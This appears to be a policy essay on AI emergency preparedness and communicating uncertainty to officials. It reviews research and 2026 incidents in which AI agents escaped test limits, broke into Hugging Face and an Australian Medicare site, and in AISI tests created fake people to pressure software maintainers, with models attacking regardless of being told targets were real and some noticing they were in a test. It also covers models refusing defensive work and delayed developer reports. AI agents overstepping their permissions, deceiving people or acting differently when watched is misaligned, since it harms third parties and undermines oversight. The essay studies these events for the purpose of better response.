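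A number may lead officials and the public to do the wrong thing even if they understand it perfectly. Jesper Akesson and colleagues studied this early in the Covid-19 pandemic, in an online experiment with 3,610 people in Britain and the United States. They showed some participants a high expert estimate of how infectious the virus was, others a low one, and the rest neither. The more infectious people believed the virus to be, the less willing they were to keep their distance from others. The researchers called this a "fatalism effect", because staying at home seems pointless to people who think they will catch the virus whatever they do.

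In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 127 papers on messages meant to frighten people into protecting themselves, covering more than 27,000 participants. On average, however, these messages worked, with an effect of 0.29 standard deviations, and they worked better when they told people what they could do. This fits fairly well with the earlier result, because telling people that a virus is more infectious makes any single precaution look less useful, whereas a good warning comes with a precaution that works. A hospital's staff might not bother changing their passwords if they are told "The agent can get past any password", but "It is using old passwords, so change yours now" gives them a reason to do it.

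People also become less keen on a precaution when they hear that it may not work. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* reports two trials from 2025, in Norway and the United States, about wearing glasses to avoid Covid-19. Participants who read about the uncertainty of the evidence were less likely to say they would wear them, which is reasonable. An adviser shouldn't hide such doubts, but can add that the precaution takes little effort. Winning more trust may not solve the problem either. *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions* describes experiments with 3,761 people that raised trust in science but did not change participants' plans to keep their distance, wash their hands, wear masks or get vaccinated. This is a reason not to give too much weight to the trust ratings above.

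Officials often hesitate to warn people because the warning may turn out to be wrong. The best-known evidence that false alarms do harm comes from a 2009 study of American tornadoes by Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter. They found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in places where false alarms had been more common. A rise of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths. The study is more persuasive than most surveys because it measured actual casualties, although these places may differ in other ways that the researchers could not fully allow for.

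In a 2015 experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, participants played a game in which they decided each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice, with advice from a computer. They followed the advice less when it had often been wrong, but the effect was modest. Telling them the probability of freezing improved both their decisions and their willingness to follow the advice. If no attack comes, a warning that "the agent is about to attack your hospital" has obviously failed, but a warning of a 30 per cent chance hasn't obviously done so. The participants were not officials, but they made repeated decisions with consequences in the game, much as an emergency planner does in reality.

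The other common reason for keeping quiet is fear of panic, which led Kan's government to hide its worst case in 2011. Disaster researchers have found that mass panic is rare. Survivors of the London bombings of July 2005 mostly described people helping strangers in the dark. Guylène Proulx and Jonathan Sime staged experimental evacuations of an underground station in Newcastle and reported them in a 1991 paper whose title includes the question "why not tell people the truth?" When passengers heard only an alarm bell, many carried on waiting, and the station was still not empty after almost 15 minutes. When staff used the loudspeakers to tell passengers what was happening and where to go, the station emptied in about six minutes.

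People can overreact without panicking. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave. That advice covered a few thousand people, but about 144,000 left. They left calmly, and their decision was understandable given how confused the official statements had been. In an AI incident, the equivalent might be every hospital in the country disconnecting its booking system because nine had received a warning. An adviser can reduce that risk by naming the hospitals that should act and telling the rest why they don't need to.

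### One judgement written three ways

At four o'clock in the hospital example, seven of the nine other groups are still unchecked. The adviser thinks there is about a 30 per cent chance that the agent is in at least one of them.

A vague version would be, "There is a serious possibility that the agent has reached other hospitals." Kent's board could have read that as anything from 20 to 80 per cent. The health secretary learns that somebody is worried, but cannot tell whether the risk justifies cancelling several thousand appointments.

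With the British yardstick, the adviser would write, "It is unlikely that the agent has reached other hospitals." This is more exact for readers who know the table, but others will probably be falsely reassured that the other hospitals are safe. Kent saw this problem too, and pointed out that if his analysts called it "unlikely" that Fidel Castro would try to shoot down an American spy plane, they meant there was about a one-in-four chance that he would.

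A fuller version takes perhaps twenty seconds to read aloud:

> "The chance that the agent is in at least one of the seven hospital groups we haven't checked is about 30 per cent, but it could be anywhere from 20 to 40. We aren't very confident in that figure, because we have only the developer's account of what the agent did and haven't seen the logs. We expect results from four of the seven by seven o'clock. If all four are clean, the chance roughly halves."

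The last sentence comes from a short calculation. Assume that if the agent has spread, it has reached just one group, that all seven are equally likely, and that the checks never miss it. After four clean results, only three of the seven hiding places remain, so the chance becomes:

(0.30 × 3/7) ÷ (0.70 + 0.30 × 3/7) ≈ 0.16

The health secretary can now weigh the risk against the harm of cancelling appointments. Suppose she thinks that leaving the agent loose overnight would be five times as bad as cancelling them, and that disconnecting would stop it completely. Disconnecting is then worthwhile if the chance that the agent is loose is above 1 in 5. The adviser's whole range is at or above that level, so her decision doesn't depend on whether the true figure is 25 or 35 per cent. She can disconnect all seven unchecked groups at five o'clock and plan to reconnect them at seven if the four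 results are clean, because the chance would then be 16 per cent, which is below her threshold. The adviser has also told her that the developer's logs would do most to improve the estimate, so she knows to ring the developer in the meantime.

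## 2024–2026: government plans for AI emergencies

The health secretary needs the developer to answer when she calls at five o'clock, and to be willing to share its logs. She also needs staff who have practised disconnecting seven hospital groups, and the authority to do it. Since 2024, researchers have studied whether governments could count on any of this in an AI emergency. They have mostly concluded that governments could not, though some of the evidence is thin.

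### Three invented emergencies

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how the US government would cope with three hypothetical emergencies. In the first, a company uses an AI system to speed up its research and eventually loses control of the system. In the second, a foreign state steals a powerful model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. In the third, a company publishes a model's weights, and within months people are using the model to develop biological weapons.

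For each emergency, the researchers wrote a plausible story, then asked how officials would learn of it, what they could do and where the process would break down. They did not estimate how likely the stories were, and admitted that one account of an AI takeover "on its own seems quite unlikely".

Officials might not hear of the danger. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report the results of safety tests, but not anything alarming they noticed outside formal tests. If a warning did arrive, the junior official who received it might not know whom to tell. A senior official might not see why an AI system that was good at AI research was a security problem, and even an official who understood this would have had no plan to follow.

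Wasil and colleagues suggested that officials interview researchers at the three to five leading developers about once a month. They also wanted inspectors inside the companies, as the US nuclear regulator has at power stations, and a hotline whose staff could recognise an AI emergency. They proposed a new office to keep emergency plans ready. The plans would include the observations that should trigger each one, a flowchart of first steps and phone numbers for people at AI companies. Wasil and colleagues said this work needs people who can forecast AI capabilities and analyse threats, skills many machine-learning engineers have not learned.

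Monthly interviews might have revealed TEPCO's tsunami estimate before 2011. But the researchers wrote both the emergency scenarios and the assessment, and no official had to make a decision.

### Four meetings about a cyberattack

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise in which RAND, an American research organisation, asked people to make decisions. RAND ran the exercise four times from the spring of 2025. The 50 participants included seven current or former senior officials, ten current or former government staff, and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Everyone in the fourth group had government experience, compared with one of the twelve people in the third.

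Participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. They first heard that a huge cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half of the exercise, set a week later, they learned that AI agents acting on their own had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world, with no known motive.

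All four groups argued about who was responsible, because the answer changed what they wanted to do. Participants said that an attack by China would be an act of war, and that the United States would have to act first to protect places such as Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted China in a broad coalition, and if AI agents were responsible, they needed China's help quickly to stop the spread. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so a wrong guess on the first day might rule out the right response later. Participants therefore looked for what RAND calls "no-regret" responses, which would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of water and power companies.

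Participants also said they would favour more aggressive action, even if disruptive, if they did not know whether another attack was coming. This is a reason to give officials at least a rough probability of a second attack, since numerical probabilities made the professionals in Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser's experiments more cautious.

Much of what the groups asked for did not exist. They wanted to know which systems to disconnect first and how that would affect the economy, and they doubted the government could organise a large shutdown. They noted that most AI experts work for private companies, and that the owners of the affected networks would have to tell the government what the agents were doing. Two groups discussed what to ask of the public. Some participants thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment needed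 for the recovery.

The exercise is good evidence of what experienced people ask for in a crisis, since four groups asked for much the same things. It cannot show whether a plan would have improved their decisions, because none of them had one. RAND may give later groups a ready-made plan to criticise. The exercise was also easier than a real incident in that an expert briefed each group and answered its questions, and after a week everyone knew who was responsible, which a real adviser might never find out.

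*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, found a more basic problem, which is that governments and companies have not agreed on what "loss of control" means or how bad such an incident must be to trigger an emergency response. The study uses the term for cases where people can no longer adequately restrain an AI system that acts on its own. In the hospital case, the developer might record the intrusion as a routine fault while the health service declares an emergency, each following its own rules.

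### Britain's missing levers

In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, concluded that British ministers lacked the legal powers to respond to AI-enabled disasters such as a terrorist attack or the disruption of critical infrastructure, TIME reported. Its 34 proposals included powers to make technology companies share information and to restrict public access to a model in an emergency. Companies would also have to report serious security incidents, and officials would hold regular exercises.

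Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the report, warned that ministers who needed to act within hours might pull levers and find "they're not really attached to anything". He accepted that companies would release more dangerous models than he would like, and wanted Britain to prepare for the consequences. This is realistic for a country with limited influence over American companies, but that limited influence also restricts what the new powers could do. A minister could perhaps block British users from a model within hours, but the logs that would explain the incident could still be out of reach on a server in California.

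### China's four levels

China has added AI to the emergency system it already uses for earthquakes and epidemics. Its emergency law divides the work into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new national emergency plan in February 2025 listed AI security incidents beside natural disasters and infectious diseases. Seven months later, a national standards committee issued guidelines for companies that offer generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, and set out what to do in each phase.

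Zhang and colleagues compared the Chinese rules with European and American ones, and found that China's deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security failures, and less with preventing catastrophes. They wanted developers to decide in advance which dangerous abilities they would test for, and what precautions they would take if a model had them. They also suggested that a company in trouble could call on outside experts who had already been vetted. That would save an adviser from checking credentials during an incident.

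If everyone in the room shares a scale and knows what "level two" means, they can spend their time deciding whether the incident has reached it. But the guidelines are for companies and are not binding.

Chinese officials faced a small test early in 2026, when technology companies and local governments began widely using an AI agent called OpenClaw. China's computer emergency team warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important production data. Regulators moved quickly to restrict it in government agencies and state-owned companies, and an industry alliance issued security advice to organisations. Restricting one product for a defined group of users is much easier than finding an agent that has already escaped human control, so the episode is weak evidence of how China would handle a live incident on the scale of the hospital case.

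### How bad is it?

Officials need a way to tell a serious incident from a minor one. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) treats loss of control as a matter of degree. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses a stricter definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report. AI systems must be operating outside anyone's control, and regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. The agent in the hospital case would not meet this definition unless it had spread a long way.

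Gruetzemacher proposes three classes of severity. In the lowest, officials would monitor more closely and act against particular systems. In the highest, they would accept catastrophic damage from their own response to prevent something worse. He also separates accidents, such as several AI systems interacting too fast for people to supervise, from cases where an AI system works against its operators. For accidents, he recommends automatic interruptions agreed in advance, like the trading halts triggered when a stock market falls too fast. For a system that adapts to what people do, he wants officials to authorise each step deliberately.

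The distinction is useful for planning but hard to apply during a live incident, and the two specialists in the hospital case disagree about how it applies. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework and argues that a response should still work when both are poor. That may be possible for the automatic measures, but for the others, someone has to advise the minister which kind of incident it is or find an option that suits both kinds.

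His classes also describe how drastic the response would be, so officials still need to know which observations put an incident in which class. For the hospital software, officials could agree beforehand to raise the level if investigators confirm a login at a second hospital group, or if any hospital has to postpone urgent surgery. They can check either of these without having to work out what the agent is trying to do.

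### What a government cannot improvise

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments spend too much effort guessing which emergency will come. Pandemic flu topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the country then faced a coronavirus that people could spread without symptoms. The paper proposes asking instead what a government must be able to do in many different emergencies.

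The collected scenarios were of four types: biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control, and the use of AI to concentrate power. To avoid a selection of only vivid scenarios, three yes-or-no features were varied within each type, giving eight combinations per type. For cyberattacks, the features were whether anyone intended the harm, whether only a few people had access to the AI, and whether a person had to approve its actions.

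They then listed 65 capabilities a government might need. For each capability in each scenario, they asked whether it would help, whether a competent government could manage it without preparation, and whether anything else could take its place. They also rated how much good it would do and how much it might harm other people. With 28 scenarios, there were 1,820 pairs to rate, and the team had time for only 13 of the 65 capabilities.

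All but one of the 13 capabilities generally needed preparation. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of them at once, and none of the 12 had a substitute, so a government that lacked one might fail even with the other 11. Governments did better in biological and cyber emergencies, where existing institutions could do part of the work.

Getting institutions to work together ranked near the top under almost every way of setting priorities. But it seems rarely to be enough, since it qualified in just 4 per cent of scenarios when the researchers counted only actions that could stop a crisis.

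These ratings are the team's own judgements, with at most two for each pair, and the team calls them illustrative. But its main advice takes so little effort that it is worth following anyway. The team wants governments to name a lead institution for each type of crisis and find out which working relationships with developers and allies already exist. Chatham House (2026), a London research institute, likewise wants governments to connect experts in different countries before a crisis. Mengesha and colleagues cite the institute's finding that in the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and Covid-19, people built these networks only after the crisis had begun.

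Chatham House also wants experts and ministers to plan how to explain an AI crisis in a way that wins public support without causing panic. False information may make this harder. The Alan Turing Institute's security centre has warned that people use AI after terrorist attacks to spread disinformation and incite violence (Horton, 2026, *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*).

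A written plan is little help to people who are reading it for the first time. Britain went to war in 1939 with a "War Book" that told each department what to do, versions of which dated back to 1911. Mason's *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State* draws on the memoirs of Ronald Wells, a civil servant who had worked on the book since 1935. Despite the long preparation, it was a mistake to assume that officials who had never seen the book could simply activate it.

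### When developers have to report

Several governments now require AI developers to report serious incidents. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027, as does a similar law in Illinois, according to The Paypers (November 2026), in "New York RAISE Act". The European Union has a code of practice that developers of the most capable general-purpose models can follow to show that they comply with its AI Act. The code is voluntary, but developers who don't sign have to show in some other way that they meet the Act's requirements. Zhang and colleagues and The Paypers give these deadlines:

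| Rule | Type of incident | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| California, SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |

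In the hospital case, the developer noticed the agent at three o'clock and the official has to decide at five. If California's shortest reporting deadline is counted from when the developer noticed, it still falls 22 hours after the decision. The report would also go to officials in Sacramento, not London.

The developer may not know whether the incident qualifies for the 24-hour deadline. Cancelled appointments probably don't amount to an imminent risk of death, but an agent that has reached an intensive care unit might. The company needs to know how far the agent has spread to choose between 24 hours and 15 days, and nobody knows that yet. A better rule for live incidents would require an early report whenever a developer can't rule out serious harm. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) comes closer to what an adviser needs. It proposes notice to a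 government agency within 24 hours and powers for the agency to investigate the cause.

One very useful principle in the European code is that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The 1998 US law on sharing Y2K information rested on similar reasoning.

Reports help only if the government can act on them. The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, argues that "reporting is not response" and that the United States has no federal plan for an AI system that crosses a dangerous threshold. Reporting rules will probably be more useful after an incident, when investigators want to know what happened and whether it has happened before.

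### What Britain could use tonight

British advisers could call the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre, though neither has a right to see everything on a developer's servers. On 7 September 2026, after a summer of incidents involving AI agents, the government announced money for an "agentic AI incident response capability" in a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026). An adviser should find out now who staffs this capability, whether they can be reached at night, and whether any developer has agreed to give them its logs. In October the government followed this with "a suite of measures" (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026), including, as Muncaster reported, changes to the law.

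The main emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, lets ministers make temporary regulations when an emergency threatens serious damage and existing laws may not be enough. The hospital intrusion might not meet that test until the agent had reached all nine of the other groups. The health secretary can probably have the hospitals disconnected without emergency law, because they belong to a public health service. Getting logs from an unwilling company abroad would be much harder.

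The newer Cyber Security and Resilience Bill may help with reporting. In March 2026 the government was asked in Parliament whether the bill's incident criteria would capture new kinds of failure by AI systems in critical infrastructure. Narayan (2026) replied, in *Artificial Intelligence*, that the bill makes "vital updates" to the existing rules for network security. An official planning for a live incident would want a more specific answer, such as whether a hospital has to report an AI agent that logged in with a valid password and did no damage.

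Britain's risk planning also fits AI badly. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the national risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, and those with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in a year. The government treats AI as a long-term pressure rather than a possible sudden emergency. In 2026 it tested 23 of its general crisis-response abilities, but the researchers found that no public body was responsible for working out which abilities an AI emergency would need.

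### How much power should ministers have?

Some American legislators have proposed a Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow, restrict, suspend or shut down a model, depending on the severity of the threat. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill* reports a maximum penalty of $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency shutdown order. Companies would also have to report certain incidents and preserve the evidence. They currently have no duty to keep any means of shutting their systems down, according to *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*. Supporters have a strong argument here, since a company can't obey a shutdown order if it has no way to shut the system down.

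A proposed amendment would create shutdown powers in Britain too, though the government has not approved it. TechRound quotes a critic, Kairinos, who thinks such powers should be a last resort because anyone who needs them has already missed the warning signs. This is a fair point about prevention, but people miss warning signs in most emergencies, and officials still have to respond.

Overreaction is a more serious worry. Frightened ministers might shut down a model that thousands of businesses and hospitals depend on, and cause more harm than the incident would have, as moving frail patients did at Fukushima. The RAND participants said uncertainty would make them more aggressive, and two of the groups also raised concerns about security and civil rights when discussing building shutdown switches into many products. A government could also misuse the powers. Mengesha and colleagues suggest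 that officials who fear this accept only measures that require money and effort from the state without endangering anyone else.

Other people worry that developers will control the response, because governments depend on them for experts, access and evidence. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. An institute that needs a company's permission to test its models may hesitate to recommend shutting one down. A developer could also exaggerate the danger of a rival's model. Putting inspectors inside the companies, as Wasil and colleagues suggest, would give officials better information, but inspectors who spend years in one company may come to see things as its staff do. Officials could move inspectors between companies regularly and ask for a second opinion from someone who has never worked with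 the company involved.

LawAI, a research group that studies law and AI, takes a position between these. It argues for "radical optionality", which means avoiding heavy regulation now while quickly building the institutions, information channels and legal powers that a government might need later. Getting anyone to do this is difficult. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, asked 24 American experts to rate 11 categories of legal and policy measures over three rounds, and found limited optimism that the measures were feasible. But the experts answered in early 2025, before the incidents of 2026 made the subject much more familiar to politicians.

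Emergency powers vary greatly in the harm they do when used wrongly, although they are treated as a single package in much of this argument. If ministers shut down a widely used model by mistake, patients could miss treatment and companies could lose a day's work. Such an order should probably expire within a day or two unless someone outside the minister's office agrees to extend it. A power to demand logs within the hour carries much less risk. In the hospital case it would have helped at four o'clock, and if the incident had proved trivial, the developer would have lost an hour of an engineer's time.

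## June to December 2026: what officials were told about AI incidents

In the summer of 2026 governments had few of these powers. AI agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond the limits their operators had set and reached other people's systems, and officials mostly found out when somebody chose to tell them. The public record of these incidents contains many dates and statements but very little of the advice ministers received.

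### Two models withdrawn

On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Someone in the government presumably had a view of what the models could do, but outsiders can't easily judge it. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its framework for testing new models, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

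The reversal after 19 days could mean that advisers correctly identified a problem and Anthropic fixed it, or that the first assessment was wrong. These explanations lead to opposite lessons, and outsiders can't tell which is right without seeing the advice.

### Hugging Face found out first

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that someone had attacked its servers. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, pieced together most of these dates:

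| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's models attack Hugging Face | 9–13 July |
| Hugging Face, having detected the attack, tells the public | 16 July |
| OpenAI staff see signs of the escape in their own systems | 18–19 July |
| First notice to the US government | Not public |
| First advice to senior officials | Not public |
| OpenAI tells the public that its models were responsible | 21 July |
| Both companies correct or extend their accounts | 28–29 July |

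In this case the victim noticed the attack before OpenAI did, whereas in the hospital case the developer noticed first. OpenAI's staff seem to have begun to understand what had happened only five days after the attack ended. An adviser who called the company on 17 July to ask whether any of its agents had escaped might have received an honest "no". So a developer's silence is weak evidence that its systems are working as intended, and an adviser should ask what the company has checked as well as what it has found.

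Reuters reported that Hugging Face had told the FBI, but Forlini could not establish when, and the FBI declined to comment.

The known extent of the incident kept changing. On 28 July OpenAI said its models had broken into four accounts on four public services, but did not name the services. Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, said that the agent had accessed its systems too. The next day Hugging Face amended its own report to say that the agent had used something one of Modal's customers was running on Modal, and that Modal's own infrastructure was not compromised. A minister who is told that Modal was breached might disconnect every department that uses it, when a single phone call might be enough if the breach was limited to one customer.

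OpenAI also said in July that it had "not identified any other activity at the level of severity or scale" of the attack on Hugging Face. By 12 August its security team had documented a break-in at an Australian government website. The July statement may still be accurate, since the Australian intrusion seems to have been smaller. But few readers would have guessed from it that the company's records contained evidence of more break-ins. If OpenAI had said what share of those records it had searched, officials could have judged how far to rely on the statement.

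Hugging Face's engineers tried to use Anthropic's models to help fight the attack, but the models refused much of the work because of their safety rules, so the engineers switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Before an incident, a government response team should find out which models it can use for this work and decide whether it is willing to give them its logs.

### Describing what an agent "wanted"

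Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI likewise said its models were pursuing the answer to a test problem. Anthropic, whose models had also got into outside organisations during tests, used similar but more worrying language, writing of "motivated reasoning" and of a model "willing" to take harmful actions. In *Anthropic's AI cyber incidents raise questions over how frontier models are trained*, Woodward and Rogoyski called the company's statement more candid than most, but objected that its language implied intent and could mislead or alarm people.

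Their objection applies equally to the reassuring version. "It wasn't trying to break things" sounds like a promise about what the agent will do next, which nobody could make. Carreira did have good evidence for a narrower claim, because every destructive command the agent sent to the cloud service was a dry run that changed nothing. An adviser can report that observation and let the minister judge how much it shows.

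Describing an agent's intent, as in "it is looking for the answers to a test", can help investigators guess where it will go next, but such descriptions work best when labelled as hypotheses. In the hospital case, the two specialists could agree that "the agent has sent no traffic since half past four", but not that "the agent has given up" or "the agent is hiding".

### What legislators could find out

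Representative Casar and dozens of other members of Congress sent a request to OpenAI and Anthropic on 10 August, according to his *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). Both companies replied with some information, but on 2 September Casar said neither had been as open as the members had asked. Later that month, senators from both parties were still sending OpenAI questions about Hugging Face, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

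In November, 26 members of the House of Representatives formed an AI safety caucus. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, reports that the caucus plans to bring developers, independent experts and government officials together to brief lawmakers after an incident. This would at least let the experts question the developers' account in front of lawmakers, though it would not give anyone a right to see the logs.

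### The testers' own incident

On 28 July, the day OpenAI expanded its account, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of the institute's research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in a routine cyber test had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". AISI had given them internet access and switched off some safety filters to see what the models could do.

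| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| First unsanctioned action | 26 July |
| AISI detects it | 28 July |
| AISI contains it | About an hour later |
| First notice to government | 28 July, since AISI is a government body |
| First advice to a minister | Not public |
| Public statement | 4 August |
| Account to Parliament | 7 September |
| Further findings on the cause | October |

The start date comes from the AI Incident Database's *AI Security Institute (United Kingdom)*, the one-hour figure from CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment*, and the date of the statement from MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026).

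AISI's investigators counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source software project and created fake people to pressure its maintainers. According to Out-Law, AISI said it was not aware of any real-world harm but called the matter "a serious security incident that warrants scrutiny, transparency, and action".

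AISI told the public a week after detecting the incident. OpenAI had taken two or three days in July, counting from when its staff saw signs of the escape. AISI's statement still struck the right tone, because it gave a count, described the worst case and did not play down the incident because no harm was known. It also admitted a failing. Dunton, in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, reports that AISI thought active monitoring would have revealed the behaviour sooner. The institute contained the agents quickly after noticing them, but this was easier for it than for most, because it owned the machines, held the records and could stop the test without asking anybody.

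The cause took longer to understand. In October AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), for which researchers replayed the scenario with Mythos 5. The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real person unconnected with the test, although it often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less but more often remarked that they were in a test, so it is hard to know how they would behave outside one.

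### A minister's account to Parliament

Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, on 4 September. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked what the government made of the Hugging Face attack, what reporting requirements applied to such incidents, and whether he thought those requirements were adequate. She gave him until 18 September to reply.

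Three days later Narayan described the summer's incidents in a written statement to Parliament (HCWS314). It came 53 days after Hugging Face's announcement and almost five weeks after AISI's. That is slow, although Parliament is normally away for most of August. No minister needed the statement for an urgent decision, but hospitals and companies running their own agents might have used the information earlier.

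Narayan explained the incidents well in his statement to Parliament. He said that the agents had been working for hours or days with little human involvement, that one group of hundreds had coordinated over several days, and that some had tried to get real people to act for them. He included AISI's incident alongside the companies' incidents. He also warned that AI might advance faster than the methods for controlling it, and that this could be a significant risk to public safety and national security.

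Narayan was much less careful in expressing his confidence. He said that existing security measures and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents. In the British intelligence yardstick, that phrase means a probability of at least 95 per cent. He may have meant only "very probably", since a minister's statement isn't an intelligence assessment, but readers in government could easily take the phrase in its official sense. He didn't say who had made the judgement or how they had tested it.

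The sentence is also easy to misread. Narayan meant measures taken by the people running the agents. Later in the statement he said that the affected organisations had all met their countries' cyber security standards. A hospital manager who remembered only the earlier sentence would think that following those standards was enough to keep an agent out, when it had not been.

Narayan tried to reassure by saying that all the incidents had started in testing or development, and that in some of them the models had been told they were in a simulation and still believed it after reaching the real internet. AISI's October experiment makes this less reassuring. If Mythos 5 attacked just as often when researchers told it the target was real, correcting the model's mistake might not have stopped it. The experiment covered only one model and one incident, so Narayan's explanation may well hold for others,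 but he could have called it a hypothesis.

The biggest omission from Narayan's statement was the Australian break-in, which he couldn't have reported. By 7 September OpenAI had known about it for at least 26 days, but nothing suggests that it had told the British government. It emailed the Australian government three days after his statement. However, OpenAI had promised in July to publish more after a full internal review, so Narayan could have written, "The companies are still searching their records, and we expect to hear of more incidents."

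### Ninety-two days to the prime minister's office

The website was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which publishes figures on Australia's public health insurance. Services Australia, which runs Medicare, is responsible for the site. An internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got in and retrieved both public and non-public data.

On 23 November, the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a senator had requested. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from these documents. The times are Australian, and American accounts date the break-in to 18 June because of the time difference.

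| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Agent gets into the portal | 19 June, around 4–5 a.m. |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the break-in | By 12 August |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September, 2.42 a.m. |
| Services Australia's staff see the email | 11 September, 2.12 p.m. |
| Its security team confirms the weakness | 15 September |
| The prime minister's office and national cyber officials hear | 19 September |
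| Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 23 September, US time |
| Government releases the correspondence | 23 November |

News of the break-in took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. For the first 54 days, as far as the documents show, OpenAI had not recorded the break-in, which it found by reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". For the next 29 days, the company knew but did not tell Services Australia. The news then took nine days to move through the Australian government. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*, reports the prime minister's anger at the company, and the dates support him. But the longest delay came before anyone at OpenAI had noticed the break-in, and a faster reporting rule would not have shortened it.

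The 29-day delay is harder to excuse. OpenAI probably spent some of that time working out what the agent had done, and a company that reports every oddity in its logs will waste other people's time. But OpenAI had been through the Hugging Face incident a month earlier and knew how such a discovery would look. It could have sent a two-line warning in August and the details in September.

OpenAI also chose a poor way to send the message. It emailed an address where the public can report security weaknesses and described the matter as a "security vulnerability". That was accurate, but it made a break-in by an AI agent look like an ordinary tip about a software fault. Nobody opened the email for almost 36 hours. OpenAI could have phoned Australia's national cyber security coordinator, whose office learned of the email nine days after OpenAI sent it.

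The content of the email was better than the choice of address. OpenAI explained roughly what the model had reached, said that its review had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or passwords, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. The phrase "Our review found no evidence" indicates that someone had looked, but not how complete the logs were or whether anyone outside OpenAI had checked.

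Services Australia's staff were right to check OpenAI's report, but they should have told officials outside the agency first. They spent the next working days confirming the weakness, with help from specialists who test the agency's defences, and began to fix it. The government therefore did not have to rely on OpenAI's word, as people outside Fukushima had relied on the plant's operator. The agency's security chief gave its other technology executives a "heads-up" on 14 September, but officials elsewhere heard nothing until the 19th, and they didn't need a confirmed finding to start work. On the 11th, someone could have sent them a message such as, "OpenAI says one of its agents broke into the Medicare statistics site in June. We haven't checked this yet. We expect to know by Tuesday."

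Agencies have good reason to hold back unverified reports, since a public inbox collects mistakes and hoaxes, and a prime minister's office that received them all would soon stop reading them. Agencies can instead decide which reports to pass on based on who sent them and what they allege, even if nobody has confirmed them. For example, a developer's report that its own AI system had entered a government system would be rare enough to pass on at once.

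### The public version

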